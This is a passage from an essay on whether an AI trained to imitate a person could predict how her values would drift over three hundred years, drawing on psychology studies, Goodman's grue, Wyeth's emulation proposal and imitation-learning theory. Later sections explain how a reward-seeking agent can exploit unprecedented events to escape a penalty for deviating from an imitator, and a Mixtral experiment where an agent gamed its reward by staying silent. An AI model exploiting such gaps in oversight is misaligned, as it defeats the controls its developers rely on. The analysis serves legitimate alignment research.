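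Later work gives the theory some support, mostly from cases where people's remaining time seemed shorter rather than longer. Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, used the pandemic as a natural experiment. They expected the threat of death to make young people choose like old ones, and the usual age difference to return once vaccines were available. They put the half-hour question to four separate samples of American adults. The table gives the share of each age group that chose the family member.

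| Survey | Participants | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021, after vaccines | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021, after vaccines | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age differences were not statistically significant in 2020 but were in 2021, as Jiang and Carstensen had predicted before collecting the data. In the last survey, the difference appeared among fully vaccinated people but not among the others, of whom there were only 142.

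This evidence is weaker than it looks. Older people chose family more often in all four surveys, and a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no difference. A rough calculation from the published percentages and group sizes puts the gap between the youngest and oldest groups at about nine percentage points in 2020 and eighteen in 2021. The change is in the expected direction but only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. The relative on offer was also one "you have not recently seen", and many young people may simply have missed their parents in April 2020, which would also explain the change.

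Limited time seems to affect what people value as well as whom they want to see. Jiang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned participants to feel that their time was either limited or expanded, and the limited-time group reported valuing calm and similar quiet feelings more. This change is closer to value drift than a change in preferred company is, and it suggests that if a person had a very long future, some of their values could move back towards those of youth.

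Other results are mixed. Bae, Jeon and Walker (2022) surveyed 271 older Koreans for *Future Time Perspective, Priority of Social Goals, and Friend Networks*. They present their findings as evidence for the theory, but note that many studies relating age to the theory's main concepts do not report consistent results. Kennedy and Mather tested the theory on a different age trend, the *positivity effect*, which is older people's tendency to attend to and remember pleasant things more, and unpleasant things less, than younger people do. In their first experiment, 236 students with an average age of about twenty answered questions about their lives. Some answered as though they expected to live to 120, some as though they had six more months of good health, and the rest answered questions unrelated to their future. The students then watched streams of photographs, each shown for a tenth of a second,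 and had to spot a landscape turned on its side. A pleasant or unpleasant picture just before the landscape makes people more likely to miss it. Pleasant pictures distract older adults more than younger ones, and unpleasant pictures distract them less.

If a sense of limited time causes this pattern, the students who imagined having six months to live should have shown it. But imagined time made little difference across three experiments, and when Kennedy and Mather added a memory test, the results went in the opposite direction from earlier findings.

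Mather proposed an alternative explanation in 2024, that the positivity effect is a by-product of an ageing brain working to calm an overactive arousal system. If so, the effect depends on the body. A woman of three hundred with the brain of a forty-year-old would show no more of it than she did at forty, while a frail woman of three hundred might show it strongly even with centuries ahead of her.

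None of this refutes the experiment with the doctor's telephone call, which was about whom people choose to spend free time with. A questionnaire that asks a healthy twenty-year-old to suppose she has six months to live may also fail to make her feel it. But neither the theory about time left nor the one about the brain explains the positivity effect by the number of years a person has lived. Extending the trend in a straight line to age three hundred assumes that something keeps accumulating, and neither theory identifies anything that would do so for this trait.

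### Simplicity and grue

When several rules fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This is a good habit, and it excludes many silly rules, such as one that follows the straight line until age 122 and then has everyone speak in rhyme. It also seems to favour the straight line over the levelling curve, so an imitator that prefers simple rules might be right to predict 2.8.

But a rule's simplicity depends on how we describe the input. In terms of age, the rule is the straight line $0.01\,(\text{age} - 20)$. In terms of years left, $r$, the rule $0.01\,(70 - r)$ is also a straight line, with the opposite slope. The third rule earlier also had a clause that kept the score from falling below 0, which arguably makes it less simple. Without that clause, a woman with two hundred years left gets a score of $-1.3$, which makes her keener on strangers than about nine in ten twenty-year-olds.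 The simplest rule therefore predicts 2.8 if we describe people by age and $-1.3$ if we describe them by time left.

Translating between the descriptions doesn't help. Let $D$ be the age at which a person dies, so her age is $D - r$. Someone who describes people by time left has to add $D$ to the age rule, which becomes $0.01\,(D - r - 20)$. Someone who describes people by age has to write the other rule as $0.01\,(70 - D + \text{age})$, which also contains $D$. As long as everyone dies at ninety, $D$ is always 90 and neither of them notices the extra quantity.

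The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that emeralds nobody digs up until after the date are blue.

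Most people reply that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start from. The word "bleen" means blue if someone examines the thing before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before the date and bleen otherwise", and would think that our word was the one whose definition mentions a date.

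Goodman's explanation for why nobody seriously expects blue emeralds was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in a great many predictions that came true, while "grue" has no such history. This is reasonable for emeralds, but it doesn't help much with the woman's case. Insurers and doctors have long predicted behaviour and health from age, but age and time left went together in nearly all of those cases, so the successes count almost equally for both. Her case is harder than Goodman's because both descriptions are natural. "She has her whole life ahead of her" is at least as ordinary a thing to say as "she is twenty".

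Simplicity can be defined more exactly as the length of the shortest computer program that states the rule. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the rule. Enough data will outweigh a difference of that size between rules that make different predictions about the data. But if two rules agree on the whole record, no entry in it can ever favor one over the other, so the preference between them will always depend on the language, or on whatever weights the learner gave the rules before it saw any data.

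It is better to find out what causes the change. The imagined telephone call from the doctor partly did this for one preference, because it changed how much time people thought they had left while their age stayed the same. Doing the same for experience would require adding two centuries of it to a person whose body and prospects stayed as they were at forty.

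## Learning how people change or only how they behave at each age

An imitator that had learned what makes people change would not need records of three-hundred-year-olds. Similarly, physicists know that half of any lump of uranium-238 will decay in about 4.5 billion years, although nobody has watched a lump for much more than a century. They count the decays over days or weeks and rely on the law that each atom has the same chance of decaying in any year, however old it is.

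Training might find a similar law for people. Write $v_t$ for what a woman values at age $t$ and $x_t$ for what happens to her in the following year. An imitator might learn only a surface regularity, $v_t = g(t)$, which gives the values that people like her typically have at each age. Or it might learn the process that turns experience into new values,

$$v_{t+1} = F(v_t, x_t).$$

The records don't determine $g$ at age 300. But $F$ takes only her values at 299 and the events of that year as inputs. If $F$ is right and doesn't depend on her age, an operator can apply it 260 times in a row and get the right answer.

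On ordinary lives, $g$ and $F$ may make almost the same predictions. Suppose people become more cautious in their seventies mostly because their friends start to die. An imitator that has learned $g$ will make a woman of 75 cautious even if all her friends are alive, while one that has learned $F$ will not. Training gives some reason to expect $F$. Some people lose their friends at thirty and others keep them until ninety, and a model that has learned the cause has a lower training loss because it predicts these people better. Training won't separate causes that nearly always occur together.

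### Wyeth's plan for a learned emulation

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a post by the AI alignment researcher Cole Wyeth, proposes a way to build an imitator that works the way the person's mind does. Wyeth suspects that an AI can share a person's values only if it contains a working copy of that person's mind. Nobody can scan a brain well enough to copy the mind directly, so he would have a program learn it from the person's behaviour, with help from physics, chemistry and psychology. He calls the result an emulation, but it is an imitator that he hopes will become as good as an emulation.

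Wyeth is optimistic because someone in a new situation uses the same brain as before. If a model works the way a woman's brain does, it should react as she would in her first earthquake, even though its training data contained no earthquakes. But he makes this argument while "setting aside continual learning for a moment", and continual learning is most of the problem over 260 years. By three hundred, everything the woman had lived through since forty would have changed her brain.

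*Continual learning* means that a system goes on learning from experience as it runs, ideally without losing what it learned before. Wyeth says later in the post that running the copy safely for a long time requires a good theory of generalization in continual learning. With such a theory, a developer could tell when a model that has learned as the woman did up to forty will go on learning as she would have afterwards. He is trying to develop one but says he has not made very much progress. When a commenter pointed out that machine-learning systems are notorious for failing outside their training range, he answered that in practice they are rapidly getting better at handling such cases. That seems true, but researchers can see the improvement only on tasks where somebody can check the answer.

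Wyeth thinks even a scanned copy of a person will tend to drift away from that person's values unless someone takes countermeasures, and that the copy would have to keep studying the person to go on understanding what they want. An imitator of a woman who died at forty can't do this, because she is no longer alive to study.

### The alien actress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that predicting someone is a different task from being them. In Wyeth's retelling, an alien actress would have to be smarter than you to predict what you will do.

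To see why, suppose we had a perfect simulation of the woman, with some randomness because people aren't entirely predictable. Each run produces one thing she might do. Training, however, scores a model on the probability it gave to what she really did, given everything she had done before. To get that probability from the simulation, we could run it many times, keep only the runs that match her real history, and count how often her actual next action follows. If her history consists of ten choices, each between two equally likely options, about one run in a thousand will match. With a hundred such choices, about one in $10^{30}$ will. More efficient methods exist, but they also tend to need a great deal of computation as the history grows.

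So a model that scores well has to do something harder than simulate the woman. Training might produce a mind that is more capable than she is and works out what she would do, as an actress works out how to play a part.

Up to forty, the actress gives the same answers as the woman. After that, the woman would change because of what happened to her, while the actress would change her performance to suit her theory of the part. If she thinks people get more stubborn as they age, she will play a woman who gets more stubborn every decade for 260 years. The character might be entirely lifelike, but her growing stubbornness would still be an artifact of the actress's theory. The actress is clever and may have an excellent theory of how people change, but her training never rewarded her for being right about anyone's life past 200.

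Wyeth calls the argument sound but thinks a solution follows from it. If a person were completely deterministic, a single run of the simulation would predict her next act with certainty, and predicting her would be no harder than being her. He therefore wants to make prediction as easy as possible by giving the model recordings of the person's brain activity along with her behaviour. The model could then simply read off a decision she has already made, so he would supply older and older recordings as training went on. He would also train the model from scratch. He warned a commenter who builds imitations of people from very long prompts that fine-tuning a large general model is unlikely to produce a copy that behaves properly in new situations, and that prompting is worse.

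The plan might well help over short periods. A developer could increase the delay between the brain recording and the act from a second to a day, or perhaps to several years. But the delay can never exceed the length of the record, and at age three hundred the latest recording would be 260 years old. In a note added to his post, Wyeth says he now considers the biggest obstacle to be ensuring that the model never has to predict the outside world. If it has to predict whether the telephone will ring, its task is no longer deterministic, however accurately it models the woman. Avoiding this would take a very carefully constructed environment, and he isn't sure how difficult that is.

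### Brains that change and weights that don't

A critic had already raised another objection to an earlier version of Wyeth's plan. People learn over months and years because their brains change, but a language model with frozen parameters, or weights, copies what a person had learned by some date and not how she learned it. The model can pick things up from the text in front of it, but the critic thought this was more like what people figure out in seconds than what they figure out in months.

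The critic's example was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and adjusting its weights. Suppose we stop it at an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. We train a second network on records of every stage of AlphaZero's progress up to that point, freeze its weights, and ask it to keep improving to 3500. A player rated 2500 would score about 0.3% against one rated 3500. The frozen network could easily copy the grandmaster, but the critic is very confident that it could not get any further, because AlphaZero's extra skill would have come from millions more games and the weight changes that followed them. On this view, the only realistic way to get something that learns like AlphaZero is to build AlphaZero, and getting something that learns like a person requires finding out how brains learn.

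Wyeth agrees that present methods would fail at this. But he argues that because people learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a person must learn too. He expects some future imitator to reach a chess rating of 3500 if it can practise on a chess simulator and plays about as many games as AlphaZero would have.

An imitator of the woman might keep its weights fixed and take in her history as text. A participant in the same argument described how a language model could in principle search positions in the board game Go as AlphaZero does, by writing them out. Each position takes a few hundred tokens, so a model that can read 200,000 tokens has room for about two hundred positions, enough to consider fourteen moves and fourteen replies to each. Even then, the weights eventually have to change for the improvement to last, and the text of the woman's 260 years would be far too long to read at once.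 Notes from a memory system would give the model the facts, but reading that a friend died in 2090 might not change a reader the way living through the death would.

The developer could instead let the weights change throughout the run. Something then has to determine how they change, and the critic worries that whatever does so will also shape the imitator's values. If we train a Pac-Man player on people who were kind to the ghosts and then let it improve by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind. The developer can't continue the imitation training past age forty either, because the woman left no later acts to imitate.

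Wyeth's reply is that the way of learning should itself come from imitation. Let $m_t$ be everything in the model that changes during the run, including any changeable weights, and let $\theta$ be what training fixes for good. The model then updates itself by a rule

$$m_{t+1} = U_\theta(m_t, x_t),$$

and training chooses $\theta$ so that the model predicts the woman's acts well across her whole recorded life. If this succeeds, $U$ does for the model what experience did for her, and the developer has found a version of $F$. The critic accepts that imitation can pick out the right rule if the developer starts with a family of learning rules that contains it. Wyeth accepts that a developer would need a very good continual-learning method to begin with. What they disagree about is whether anyone will get that far without first working out how brains learn.

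The critic seems right about fixed weights over centuries. It may still be possible to learn $U$, but forty years of one life is very little data to learn it from. A rule could also match the woman at every age up to forty and go wrong much later, for example if the brain's way of making room for new memories starts to matter only after 150 years.

### What eleven life events do to a persona

Nobody has built the imitator Wyeth wants, but we can still test whether ordinary language models have learned how experience changes people. We can give them an experience and see whether they change as people do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do AI Personas Grow?* with 11 models and 11 major life events, including a first job, marriage, redundancy and retirement.

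The researchers wrote 100 personas, combining two genders, five regions and ten personality types. Playing each persona, the model filled in a 44-item questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) on a scale from 1 to 5. It then read a short notice of an event, written in the second person, such as one saying that today was its last day at work after decades. After writing a few sentences about how it felt, it filled in the questionnaire again. A review of studies on real people gives a definite direction of change for 27 of the 55 combinations of event and trait.

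The models' personas moved about equally whether or not human studies report a direction of change. Depending on the model, a typical combination moved between 44% and 84% of personas by more than 0.1 points where the studies report a direction, and between 42% and 82% where they report none. If the models had learned how events affect people, their personas should have moved mostly where people do.

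When a persona changed on a trait with a known direction of change, it moved in that direction 52% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are averages, and the rate varied widely between events.

| Event | Change reported in people | Moves in that direction, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a job | More conscientious, less neurotic | 49–96% |
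| Promotion | More conscientious and open, less neurotic | 53–86% |
| Chronic illness | More neurotic; less extraverted, conscientious and open | 46–80% |
| Having a child | Less extraverted and conscientious | 25–63% |
| Losing a job | Less conscientious, open and agreeable | 20–59% |
| Retirement | Less conscientious | 0–39% |

People tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but every model predicted the opposite. The detailed results suggest that the models make people more conscientious whatever happens to them. This would produce good results on promotion and bad ones on retirement even if the models had learned nothing about the effects of either. Taking the median over the models, more personas rose than fell in conscientiousness after each of the eleven events, including redundancy and a diagnosis of chronic illness, and more fell than rose in openness.

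Random variation alone doesn't explain these changes. In a follow-up with eight models, Wang and colleagues had each persona fill in the questionnaire twice with no event in between, and its scores changed by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points. After an event and a written reflection, they changed by 0.100 to 0.237 points, or 1.6 to 9 times the same model's change without an event. But a retest with no event can't show whether a trivial event, such as buying a kettle, would have changed the scores as much.

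Human studies report average shifts of roughly 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, which the researchers convert to 0.035 to 0.14 points on the questionnaire. Only 11% to 16% of the personas' changes fell within that range. Between 21% and 40% went in the wrong direction, 15% to 54% were too small and 10% to 32% were too large, so the paper's summary that shifts are usually too small fits some models better than others. The test is also rather strict. A trait score is the average of eight to ten whole-number answers, so it can change only in steps of 0.1 to 0.125. The changes counted as too small were therefore no change at all, and those within range were exactly one step. The human range also describes averages over many people, and many individuals in a real survey would fall outside it too.

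The personas also changed too much like one another. The standard deviation of their changes was typically 0.19 points. The paper compares this with 0.5 to 0.8 for people and concludes that the models compress the differences between individuals three- to fourfold. But the human figures look like the spread of people's scores, not the spread of changes in those scores. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and two measurements of the same people correlate at $r$, the changes have a standard deviation of

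$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$, a plausible correlation over a few years, this gives 0.44. The compression would then be a little over twofold, which is still a serious fault in an imitator.

Changes in the personas' questionnaire scores also had little to do with changes in their decisions. The researchers gave the personas ten concrete decisions before and after each event. The correlation between changes in traits and changes in decisions ranged from 0.003 to 0.105, and it was clearly above zero for only three of the eight models. A change in a person's values should appear in their choices, but an imitator could describe itself as a changed person and still act much as it did before.

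The study also introduces a score called BFI-ADAPT, which averages

$$\max(0, \kappa)\,(2D - 1)\,M$$

over the 27 combinations with a known direction. Here $\kappa$ measures how far the answers before and after the event agree beyond chance, and $D$ is the share of changed answers that moved in the more common direction. $M$ is 1 if that direction matches the human studies and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum is 1, and 14 models scored between 0.044 and 0.348. The score ignores the size of a change except through $\kappa$, which falls as answers change more. This is sensible for a single event, after which most people stay much as they were. As a test of a three-hundred-year-old it would penalise any large change, including one the real woman would have undergone.

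### Agents whose weights change every year

In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried stored memory and changing weights together, using data from Understanding Society, a British survey that has interviewed the same households about once a year since 2009. Of the 14,104 people who took part in all fifteen rounds, they sampled 100 and built an agent for each.

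The LifeMem system turns a person's answers about life events into short statements and stores them. When the agent answers a new question, the system retrieves the five most relevant statements and gives more weight to recent ones. Each agent also has its own small set of weights added to a shared language model. After each survey round, the system trains these weights on the person's new events and on up to four older ones, which help prevent forgetting. A penalty discourages large changes in the weights between rounds.

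The researchers then asked the agents other survey questions and compared their answers with those of the real respondents. To measure change, they counted how often people and agents went from one answer to another between consecutive rounds. The table gives the distance between the two patterns (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), which is 0 if they are identical.

| What the agent had | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B | Qwen 9B |
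|---|---|---|---|
| The person's initial profile | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| Profile and life history in the prompt | 0.363 | 0.353 | 0.320 |
| Profile and five retrieved events | 0.359 | 0.384 | 0.341 |
| Profile and yearly weight updates | 0.361 | 0.344 | 0.324 |
| Profile, retrieved events and weight updates | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.306 |

The full system did best with all three models, though its lead over the alternatives in the table was statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, not for Ministral. Putting the history in the prompt was at a disadvantage, because prompts could hold only about 4,000 tokens and older events dropped out. Still, changing the weights and retrieving events together worked better than either alone, which gives some support to the view that an imitator needs both. The gains were modest. With natural logarithms the greatest possible distance is about 0.69,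 so even the best agents were far from the human pattern.

An agent could do well on this measure without having learned how people change. Each year, it was given real events from the life of the person it imitated. At age three hundred there would be no real events to give it, so it would depend on ones the simulation had made up. The measure also pools everyone together, so if one woman changed her answer and her neighbour didn't, agents that got the two the wrong way round would score just as well. And the fifty questions were mostly about circumstances such as housing, jobs, income and caring for relatives. An agent that is told of a new baby and then changes its answer about childcare has not shown any drift in its values.

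LifeMem's weights change every year, but Hexi Wang and colleagues chose the training procedure that changes them, which serves as the rule $U$. The system doesn't learn from the survey how an experience changes a person. Giving the procedure new facts each year produces a series of better snapshots, but Wyeth's plan requires a rule learned from how people themselves learn.

### Six days at work

A model that has learned how experience affects people should also reproduce those effects over days. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, simulated 300 employees over six working days. One language model wrote a story of each employee's day from randomly drawn conditions. Other models, playing the employee, read each story and rated four states at the end of the day: engagement in their work, creativity, trust in their team, and how safe they felt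 taking risks among colleagues. Of 36 models, 34 produced complete data.

The links the models produced between an employee's personality and their average state had the same direction as in human studies 84% of the time, and those between a day's conditions and the employee's state that day did so 73% of the time. Most models also produced about the right proportions of variation between people and within each person.

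But the fluctuations had very little to do with the day's conditions. Within one simulated employee, the correlation between the day's conditions and the day's state was about 0.05, against 0.20 to 0.70 in studies of real people. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that the conditions account for, which is about 0.25% for the simulated employees and 4% to 49% for real people. Many of the simulations would look realistic to someone who checked how much the employees' moods varied but not why.

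Larger models did no better, which is evidence against the idea that scale alone will produce $F$. However, all the models read the same stories. If the model that wrote them barely conveyed a heavy workload, no model reading them could have responded to it properly. The weak correlation persisted when Vaid and Whillans re-rated the stories, changed the randomness of the ratings and reworded the instructions, but these checks tested only how the stories were read, not how they were written.

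### From one event to 260 years

In a long run, an error that always has the same direction is far worse than one that varies. Suppose each major event makes an imitator 0.05 points more conscientious than it would make the woman, and that she has one such event every five years. If the shifts add up, 52 events come to 2.6 points on a scale only four points long. Errors of the same size that went up or down at random would typically come to about 0.36 points. The personas that grew more conscientious after everything, including redundancy, seem to have errors that always go in the same direction.

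But nobody knows whether the shifts would accumulate. Each persona in *Do AI Personas Grow?* went through a single event and was then reset. People often recover from an event over the following years, and an experiment that ends after a few questions can't show whether a model would. The models were also chatbots playing invented characters from a short description, which is close to the method Wyeth warned against. Their failures are therefore a reason not to run such a chatbot for centuries, but only weak evidence about an imitator trained from scratch on one person.

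Even an imitator that passed every test on ordinary lives could be wrong about three hundred. Suppose that each year the woman's values move a fraction $k$ of the way towards whatever that year's experience suggests:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + k\,(x_t - v_t).$$

If $k$ is constant, her values at forty have a weight of $(1-k)^n$ in her values $n$ years later. If $k$ is 0.0146, this weight is 56% at eighty and 2% at three hundred. If $k$ is instead 0.02 at forty and halves every forty years, the weight is again 56% at eighty, but 31% at three hundred.

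In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a reader expected a fast-running copy to diverge quickly from its original, and could imagine finding his own future self horrifying after hundreds of years of drift. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the ways their values change, and that minds are much more stable once they mature. The reader agreed that preferences get more stable with age, but said that they still change over decades and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years. So both thought that $k$ falls during a life. Unlike a uranium atom, which is as likely to decay when old as when new, a person probably changes less readily in old age than in childhood. No record shows whether $k$ would keep falling after age 122 or settle at some level above zero.

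## What an imitator does where no demonstrator has been

Imitation researchers call the people in the training data *demonstrators*. None are older than 122, so something other than data has to determine how an imitator behaves past that age. For an idealised imitator, we can work out what that is.

### Odds that no data can change

The ideal imitator considers every computer program that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next act. A program $\nu$ that is $\ell(\nu)$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell(\nu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. After reading a record $x$, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by $\nu(x)$, the probability that the program gave to the whole record, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

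$$w(\nu \mid x) \propto 2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

It makes its own prediction by averaging all the programs' predictions with these weights. This is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. No real computer could run it, because there are infinitely many programs, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded learning.

When two programs assign different probabilities to the record, the ratio of their weights can grow quickly. If one program gave each of the woman's last hundred acts a probability of 0.9 and another gave each 0.8, those acts multiply the odds in favor of the first by about 130,000. If two programs gave the same probability to everything in the record, $\nu(x)$ is the same for both, and the odds between them don't change.

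Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use this fact in the proof of their main theorem. Take any program, the parent, and an event that has never happened. Now write a second program, the child, that behaves exactly like the parent until the event happens and differently from then on. The child needs $D$ extra bits, which tell it how to recognise the event and what to do afterwards. Before the event, parent and child make identical predictions, so however long the record is,

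$$\frac{w(\text{child} \mid x)}{w(\text{parent} \mid x)} = \frac{w(\text{child})}{w(\text{parent})} \ge 2^{-D}.$$

Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to specify "past age 122, act otherwise". Then the child's odds against its parent are at least one to $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. These odds are the same whether the developer has data on forty years of one woman's life or on the whole life of everyone who has ever died before 122. The figure of 20 bits is invented and probably low, since the number 122 alone takes seven.

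More data makes unprecedented events rarer, but only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A woman living to three hundred would keep experiencing simple events for the first time, including her 123rd birthday and her 200th.

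The theorem concerns a reinforcement learning agent, which acts to get reward. Its developers penalise it for departing from what an imitator would do, which is a common way to train chatbots. The theorem shows that such an agent can wait for an unprecedented event and then pursue nearly the greatest possible reward at a small penalty, even if no demonstrator would have behaved like that. The woman's imitator has no reward to pursue, so applying a step of the proof to her is an inference, and for her the consequences are milder. Drawing acts one at a time from the weighted average, and adding each to the history, is equivalent to choosing one program at the start according to its weight and running it for the whole life. So for every million runs that follow the parent past 122, about one would follow the child, and a developer who ran a hundred copies would almost certainly never see that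 happen.

Rules of nearly equal length are a bigger problem. A rule that a trait rises for ever, a rule that it levels off and a rule that it depends on the time a person has left might differ in length by only a few bits. If one rule is three bits longer than another and both fit the record, the odds are eight to one in favour of the shorter rule, so about one run in nine follows the longer one. An ideal imitator will therefore quite often do something at three hundred that is easy to describe but wrong. It will rarely do something bizarre, because bizarre behaviour usually takes many bits to describe.

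Neural networks may share some of Solomonoff induction's bias towards simple patterns. Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's half of a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's half, and rewarded the agent when a second model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Mixtral also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. The agent soon learned that the student often said nothing when the teacher said nothing, and that an empty reply earned a safe, middling score.

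In some of the runs, the agent had a total penalty budget of 10 nats (units of natural logarithm) for the whole conversation. This is roughly enough to adopt a pattern to which Mixtral assigns a probability of one in 22,000, and it let the agent spend much of the conversation in silence. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives a friendly student no answer. So Mixtral seems to assign this simple, unhuman behaviour a higher probability than people's conversations would justify. They present the result as support for parts of their argument, since both Mixtral and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The silence also emerged only when an agent was seeking reward.

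Ordinary training does little to close such gaps. If an imitator gives a total probability of 1% to things the woman would never do, its training loss rises by only about 0.01 per choice, because the things she does still get 99% of the probability they should. But an imitator that makes ten choices a day would do something she never would about every ten days.

### Small errors over three hundred years

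One such slip might not matter much by itself, but it becomes part of the history. The imitator then has to act in a situation that may be unlike anything in the record, where it is more likely to slip again. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that these compounding slips can make the damage grow with the square of the length of the run.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator makes a mistake on a given day, measured in the situations the real person gets into. Each day has a cost between 0 and 1, and we can let it be 1 if the imitator does something the woman wouldn't. Writing $J$ for the expected total cost over $T$ days, the bound is

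$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{person}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

To see where the square comes from, suppose the imitator gets every day wrong after its first mistake. If mistakes are rare, the first one falls on any given day with probability about $\varepsilon$, and a first mistake on day $t$ makes the remaining $T - t$ days wrong too. Summing over all days gives about $T^2\varepsilon/2$ wrong days on average.

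A life of three hundred years has $T = 109{,}575$ days. The total cost can't exceed $T$, so the bound gives no information once $T^2\varepsilon$ is greater than $T$. This happens when the daily error rate exceeds $1/T$, or about 0.000009, which is one bad day in three centuries. The developer couldn't confirm that an imitator is that accurate. The woman's record covers 14,610 days, and even if the imitator matched her on all of them in a fair test, statisticians could rule out only error rates above about $3/14{,}610$, or 0.0002, with 95% confidence, which is more than twenty times $1/T$.

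This is a worst case, and an imitator may do much better. But the worst case doesn't need anything exotic. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that we can adapt to the woman. Suppose that every day she would say a promise to the dead is still binding, and that the imitator has simply learned to repeat yesterday's answer. On her record this works almost perfectly. But each day it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of giving the opposite answer by accident, and it then repeats that answer until the next accident. After $t$ days, the probability that it is giving the wrong answer is

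$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^t\right).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, accidents happen about once every 27 years. The imitator is wrong with probability 0.43 by age 67, and by 300 it is as likely to be wrong as right. A reader of the transcript would see a woman who held one view for decades and then changed her mind, although no experience led her to.

An imitator that had learned why she says yes would return to her view after a slip. Ross and colleagues give a better bound for such cases. Let $u$ be the greatest extra cost of a single mistake if the real person took over immediately afterwards. The excess cost is then at most

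$$uT\varepsilon,$$

which grows with $T$ and not with its square. If the woman could always put an out-of-character day right within a week, $u$ would be about 7, and an error rate of one in a thousand would cost at most 767 days in three hundred years. Some mistakes, such as breaking with her family for good, would take far longer to put right.

But in this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to. The training data doesn't cover those, so Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger to collect them. They run the imitator, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data, train again and repeat. They used it to train a program to steer in a kart-racing game, where a human player could show it how to get back on the track. The woman can't correct her imitator this way when it is run to age two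 hundred, because no human has lived that long.

Later work has weakened the dependence on $T^2$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitators that learn from recordings alone by minimising the logarithmic loss, as language models do. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. With $N$ candidate rules and $n$ recordings of the expert, the excess cost is then of the order of

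$$\frac{T \log N}{n},$$

where older analyses had $T^2$ in place of $T$. If the total cost of a run has a fixed upper limit, the excess doesn't grow with $T$ at all. The reason is that a long recording tests a rule at every step, so a rule that fits many whole recordings is unlikely to go wrong anywhere in a new one. With a million candidates and a thousand recordings, $\log N / n$ is about 0.014. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse relative to the expert on longer runs than on shorter ones. Tests on generating text gave a broadly similar but less tidy result.

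This is good news for imitators that work within the range of their data, but the assumptions are demanding. The expert's own rule has to be among the candidates, and the imitator has to use one rule throughout, because nothing learned about one step would carry over if every step had its own rule. People are also partly unpredictable, and Foster and colleagues prove that when experts act partly at random and every day can add to the loss, the $T^2$ is unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

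In the formula, $n$ counts recordings as long as the run. For lives of three hundred years, $n$ is zero, so the formula gives no limit. The developer could cut ordinary lives into single years and count each year as a recording, but the result would then apply only to new years that resemble the recorded ones.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A cautious imitator could ask the demonstrator what to do when its candidate programs disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator like this. It keeps a weight for each candidate model of the demonstrator, as the ideal imitator does, but it changes the weights only after acts the demonstrator chose, so its own odd behaviour never counts as evidence about the person.

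At each step, the imitator lists the few models with the most weight. It takes each possible act with the lowest probability that any listed model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models are on the list when somebody asks the woman's imitator about promises to the dead. One gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the other gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.8. The imitator says yes with probability 0.2, says no with probability 0.1, and asks her with the remaining 0.7. It hardly ever asks her when the models agree.

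A parameter $\alpha$ sets the length of the list, and a smaller $\alpha$ includes models with less weight. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the true model of the demonstrator is very likely to stay on the list forever. Apart from asking, the imitator then never gives an act a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to limit the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, including disasters. They also prove that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step have a finite sum, so the probability of asking tends to zero.

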